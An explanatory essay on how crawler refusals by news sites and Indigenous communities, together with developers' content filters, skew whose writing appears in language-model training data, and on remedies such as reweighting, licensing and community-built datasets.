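Left-leaning news outlets refuse far more often than right-leaning ones. Across websites in general, left and right are almost level, and the larger difference is between sites with mixed audiences and sites with one-sided ones. This difference is new. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, mixed-audience and one-sided sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler about equally often, at 2.6% and 3.0%. Money is probably one reason for the change. A newspaper that sells its articles may lose from AI training, whereas a site that mainly wants to persuade people gains if a model repeats its views.

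Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for the effect in FineWeb, the filtered version of Common Crawl. Outlets with high factual accuracy supplied a very small share of its tokens, and that share fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. All the paper's figures show strongly partisan text growing over the same years, but they differ on how much. In one set, its share rises from 27.7% to 31.0%. In another, the two sides together rise from about 38% to 47%. The web itself also changed in those five years, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused the shift.

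An ordinary quality check would probably not show that this writing is missing. Over 20% of the older text in FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb, came from pages that their sites now block Common Crawl from collecting. Yet the share of FineWeb that scores as educational has grown from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The score measures how instructive a page seems, so this share can rise while reliable news disappears.

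### A worked example

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, also using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Among the sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site.

Suppose that a corpus contains equal amounts of text from both groups, and that the developer drops every site that bars any AI crawler. Out of 100 units of text, the reputable sites' 50 units shrink to 20 and the misinformation sites' 50 units shrink to about 45.5. The reputable share is then

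20 / (20 + 45.5) ≈ 31%

The real effect is almost certainly smaller, partly because a developer with its own crawler only has to drop the sites that bar that crawler. No single crawler is barred by as many as 60% of reputable sites.

Counts based on robots.txt also miss sites that block crawlers at the server. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. Hardly any of those misinformation sites also refused ClaudeBot in robots.txt, perhaps because a hosting or security company does the blocking for them. The ClaudeBot row below is a rough estimate that combines both kinds of refusal. It assumes that half of the reputable sites that block at the server also refuse in robots.txt.

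| Sites the developer drops | Reputable sites lost | Misinformation sites lost | Reputable share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that bar any AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% | 31% |
| Those that bar GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% | 33% |
| Those that bar Common Crawl's CCBot | 48.3% | 3.1% | 35% |
| Those that bar ClaudeBot in robots.txt or at the server | About 55% | About 28% | About 38% |

The equal starting shares are also invented. If reputable sites initially supplied 90% of the news text, the first row's refusal rates would reduce their share to 80% and raise misinformation's share from 10% to 20%.

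A lot of journalism from sites that refuse also stays in the corpus through old crawls and reposts, and some developers buy licences for it. But popular sites refuse more often and tend to have more text, so counting sites may understate the loss. Many sites object only in their terms of service. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit by Longpre and colleagues in which robots.txt restricted 5% of one Common Crawl corpus, a figure that rose to 45% when terms of service were included. A developer that honoured all those terms might have a more skewed corpus.

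The trend matters more than the exact figure. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. At those rates, the reputable share in the same example would have been 45%. Twenty months later, it had fallen to 31%. If 90% of reputable sites refused and misinformation sites kept blocking at their current rate, it would be 10%.

### When only outsiders' accounts remain

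When a newspaper refuses, other reporters have usually covered the same events, but when a small people withholds its writing, much of what remains about it is by missionaries, anthropologists, officials and tourists. The people's refusal rate in the formula is then 100%, so its own share is zero however much it has written.

Azin and colleagues note that Indigenous knowledge is already scarce online and that outsiders often wrote what there is. Image generators give some idea of the result. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) includes examples in which Americans in parliament sit on chairs, while Indigenous Americans gather around a fire. People who judged pictures of their own cultures for *Back to the Communities* (2025) suspected that such images came from tourist photographs and aid agencies' publicity. They couldn't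 check the training data, but their explanation is plausible.

Language models make similar mistakes in text. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports that they mistranslate Hawaiian stories and leave out the ʻokina, which is a letter in Hawaiian. In *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on recipes in ten languages of eastern India. The English translations usually read well but often described a different dish. Silkworms became mushrooms or ordinary meat, and a curry of star fruit and fish became one of bamboo shoots and fish. The test used only three recipes per language, and other language models did most of the marking, so it is better evidence of which errors models make than of how often they make them.

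More text may not be enough to fix this. For *TALES* (2025), 108 people from 71 regions of India checked stories that six models had written about their cultures. Errors were common, especially in Indian languages and for lesser-known regions. But when the researchers turned the errors into direct questions, the models answered surprisingly well. The models had evidently learned many of the facts but didn't use them when writing stories. So a community that gave up its archive to correct such stories might not make them more accurate.

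### Absence or misrepresentation

Indigenous people have reason to fear both being left out and having their knowledge taken. In a report by the journalist Miacel Spotted Elk, Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe robotics inventor, says AI is "threatening to distort and erase our knowledge, rather than preserve it". Spotted Elk gives the example of a set of books for learning Indigenous languages whose faulty translations probably came from AI tools. Anne Torill Nordsletta, of the Norwegian Centre for E-Health Research, has the opposite worry, that Indigenous peoples will be "invisible in the data used to build AI".

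Developers have spent years collecting whatever text they could, mostly without asking, and today's models still make these mistakes. Taking text without consent therefore doesn't prevent misrepresentation, though it does sometimes make models more capable. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 further training on 745 million tokens, one third each of Māori text from the web, English text machine-translated into Māori, and English. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 39.0% to 45.5% on exam questions that professionals had translated into Māori. Its average across all the Māori tests rose from 36.1 to 47.7, but the team had machine-translated most of those tests, which favours a model trained on machine-translated text.

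The team also had a language model rewrite all the training text, including the Māori web pages, to make it clearer and expand on its content. A Māori writer's page could therefore be in the corpus without much of their phrasing. A developer could use the same method to replace text that Māori organisations withhold. Their refusal may then lead to a model that can still use te reo but has learned more of it from machine-written text.

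Zamir and colleagues think a model can't yet learn a language directly from fewer than about 5 million words, and some languages have less text than that. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they translated each question into English and the answer back, which raised accuracy by about 14% compared with asking the model directly. Inuktitut speakers can then use the model, but its answers come from what it learned in English, including whatever outsiders wrote about Inuit.

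Sacred or restricted knowledge is clearly better left out of training data, because a community can't take back what a model has learned. The case for refusing is weaker for public history and everyday language, because models will discuss the people and imitate the language anyway. A community might sensibly withhold its ceremonies and offer its newspapers. The community should make the choice because it bears the consequences of sharing too much or withholding too much, and the CARE principles would also require this. In small-language markets, a web platform's default setting may determine what is shared before the community can decide.

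### What developers remove themselves

Minority writing can disappear from a corpus through filtering as well as refusal. Developers use filters to remove hateful, sexual or low-quality text, and these can also remove harmless writing by and about minorities.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The other two are classifiers, one for toxic text and one for abusive text. The table gives the percentage of sentences each filter flagged. It leaves out the abuse classifier, HateBERT, because it flagged less than 1% of sentences for every group.

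| People mentioned in the sentence | Slur list | Sexual word list | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 |
| People who aren't transgender | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 |
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 |
| Central Americans | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 |
| Western Europeans | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 |

Nearly all of the imbalance against transgender people, women and Central Americans comes from the sexual word list. The developers of C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, used this list to remove any text containing one of its terms, regardless of context. The slur list and the toxicity classifier flag Central Americans much less often than Western Europeans. A developer could therefore avoid much of this harm by dropping the sexual word list. The 99.3% figure is so high that it may reflect a narrow kind of page, such as sexual advertising,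 rather than ordinary writing about Central America.

The percentages also don't show how much of all writing about a group the filters would remove. Stranisci and colleagues describe them as rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, though the figures don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, the rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for people who aren't transgender they add up to 77%.

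Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One of the flagged sentences described how to examine a wart. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems gave conflicting results, so the filters probably do better on ordinary text. Still, they seem to remove a lot of text that readers would find harmless.

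The audit covers writing about minorities, regardless of who wrote it. *Not Safe for All* (2026) comes closer to testing how people write, although it examines filters for image requests, not training data. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% when the researchers put them into African American English, and 43.8% in Chicano English. The effect of dialect varied, though. The same filter flagged Jamaican English less often than standard English, and another filter missed more harmful requests when they were in dialect.

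Nobody seems to have measured how much of any one minority's writing is lost to refusals and how much to filters. Overall, filters almost certainly remove more. The Olmo team's filters, including the one that kept only English, discarded about 85% of its documents, whereas honouring refusals removed 4% to 8% of the Apertus team's tokens. The most likely exceptions are languages in which a few publishers or one web platform control much of the text. A developer worried about whose writing is missing should check its own filters before blaming people for refusing.

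### Repairing the balance

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers measure who refuses and adjust their sampling of the remaining text to compensate. In the worked example, 40% of reputable sites remain, so the developer would use each one 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times. It would use each remaining misinformation site 1 / 0.909 = 1.1 times, so the two groups would again supply equal amounts of text.

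This takes few extra resources, and developers already repeat good text more often than that. But a developer that can tell the groups apart would have little reason to restore misinformation to half of the corpus, since it could leave it out. Reweighting makes more sense for balancing regions or political views. It assumes that the sites that stay resemble those that left, which may be wrong if paywalled sites leave and free ones stay. It can't help when everyone in a group has refused, because there is nothing left to repeat. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose the method but don't test it.

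Licences can restore text that reweighting can't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and they attribute this to licensing deals. The skew will therefore differ between developers and be worst for those that can't afford licences.

In the worked example, a developer would need to license about 85% of the refusing reputable sites to restore equal shares. It could instead license a small, varied sample of them and give that sample extra weight, much as survey researchers follow up some of the people who didn't reply. For a developer that wanted to fix the balance, a local paper covering a neglected region might then be worth more than another national title. The Norwegian experiment showed that newspapers can improve a model's test scores, but it didn't test whether licences can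 correct a skew.

Communities can also write new material for AI datasets. Joshi and colleagues worked with local coordinators, explained the project, asked for consent and paid contributors $8.68 a recipe. They collected 1,060 recipes from 394 people, mostly rural women, for about $9,200 in payments, not counting staff and training. The 214,000-word collection is useful for finding errors, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too small to improve a model. Small community datasets can do more for speech. For example, ten hours of isiXhosa recordings improved a speech recogniser.

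Retrieval with permission is another option for a community that refuses training. Azin and colleagues plan to study how AI systems could defer to sources that a community has approved, and credit them, but they haven't tested this yet. The closest test is the second half of the recipe experiment, in which Joshi and colleagues gave the models background on each language and its speakers, sample translations, and instructions to preserve local terms. Every model improved, and one by Mistral went from 1 to at least 4 on a five-point scale.

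The researchers chose that material, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system would find the right documents on its own. The extra material also didn't fully overcome what the models had learned in training. With it, Gemini correctly translated the star fruit and the mortar and pestle, but it also listed a chopping board, which these cooks almost never use.
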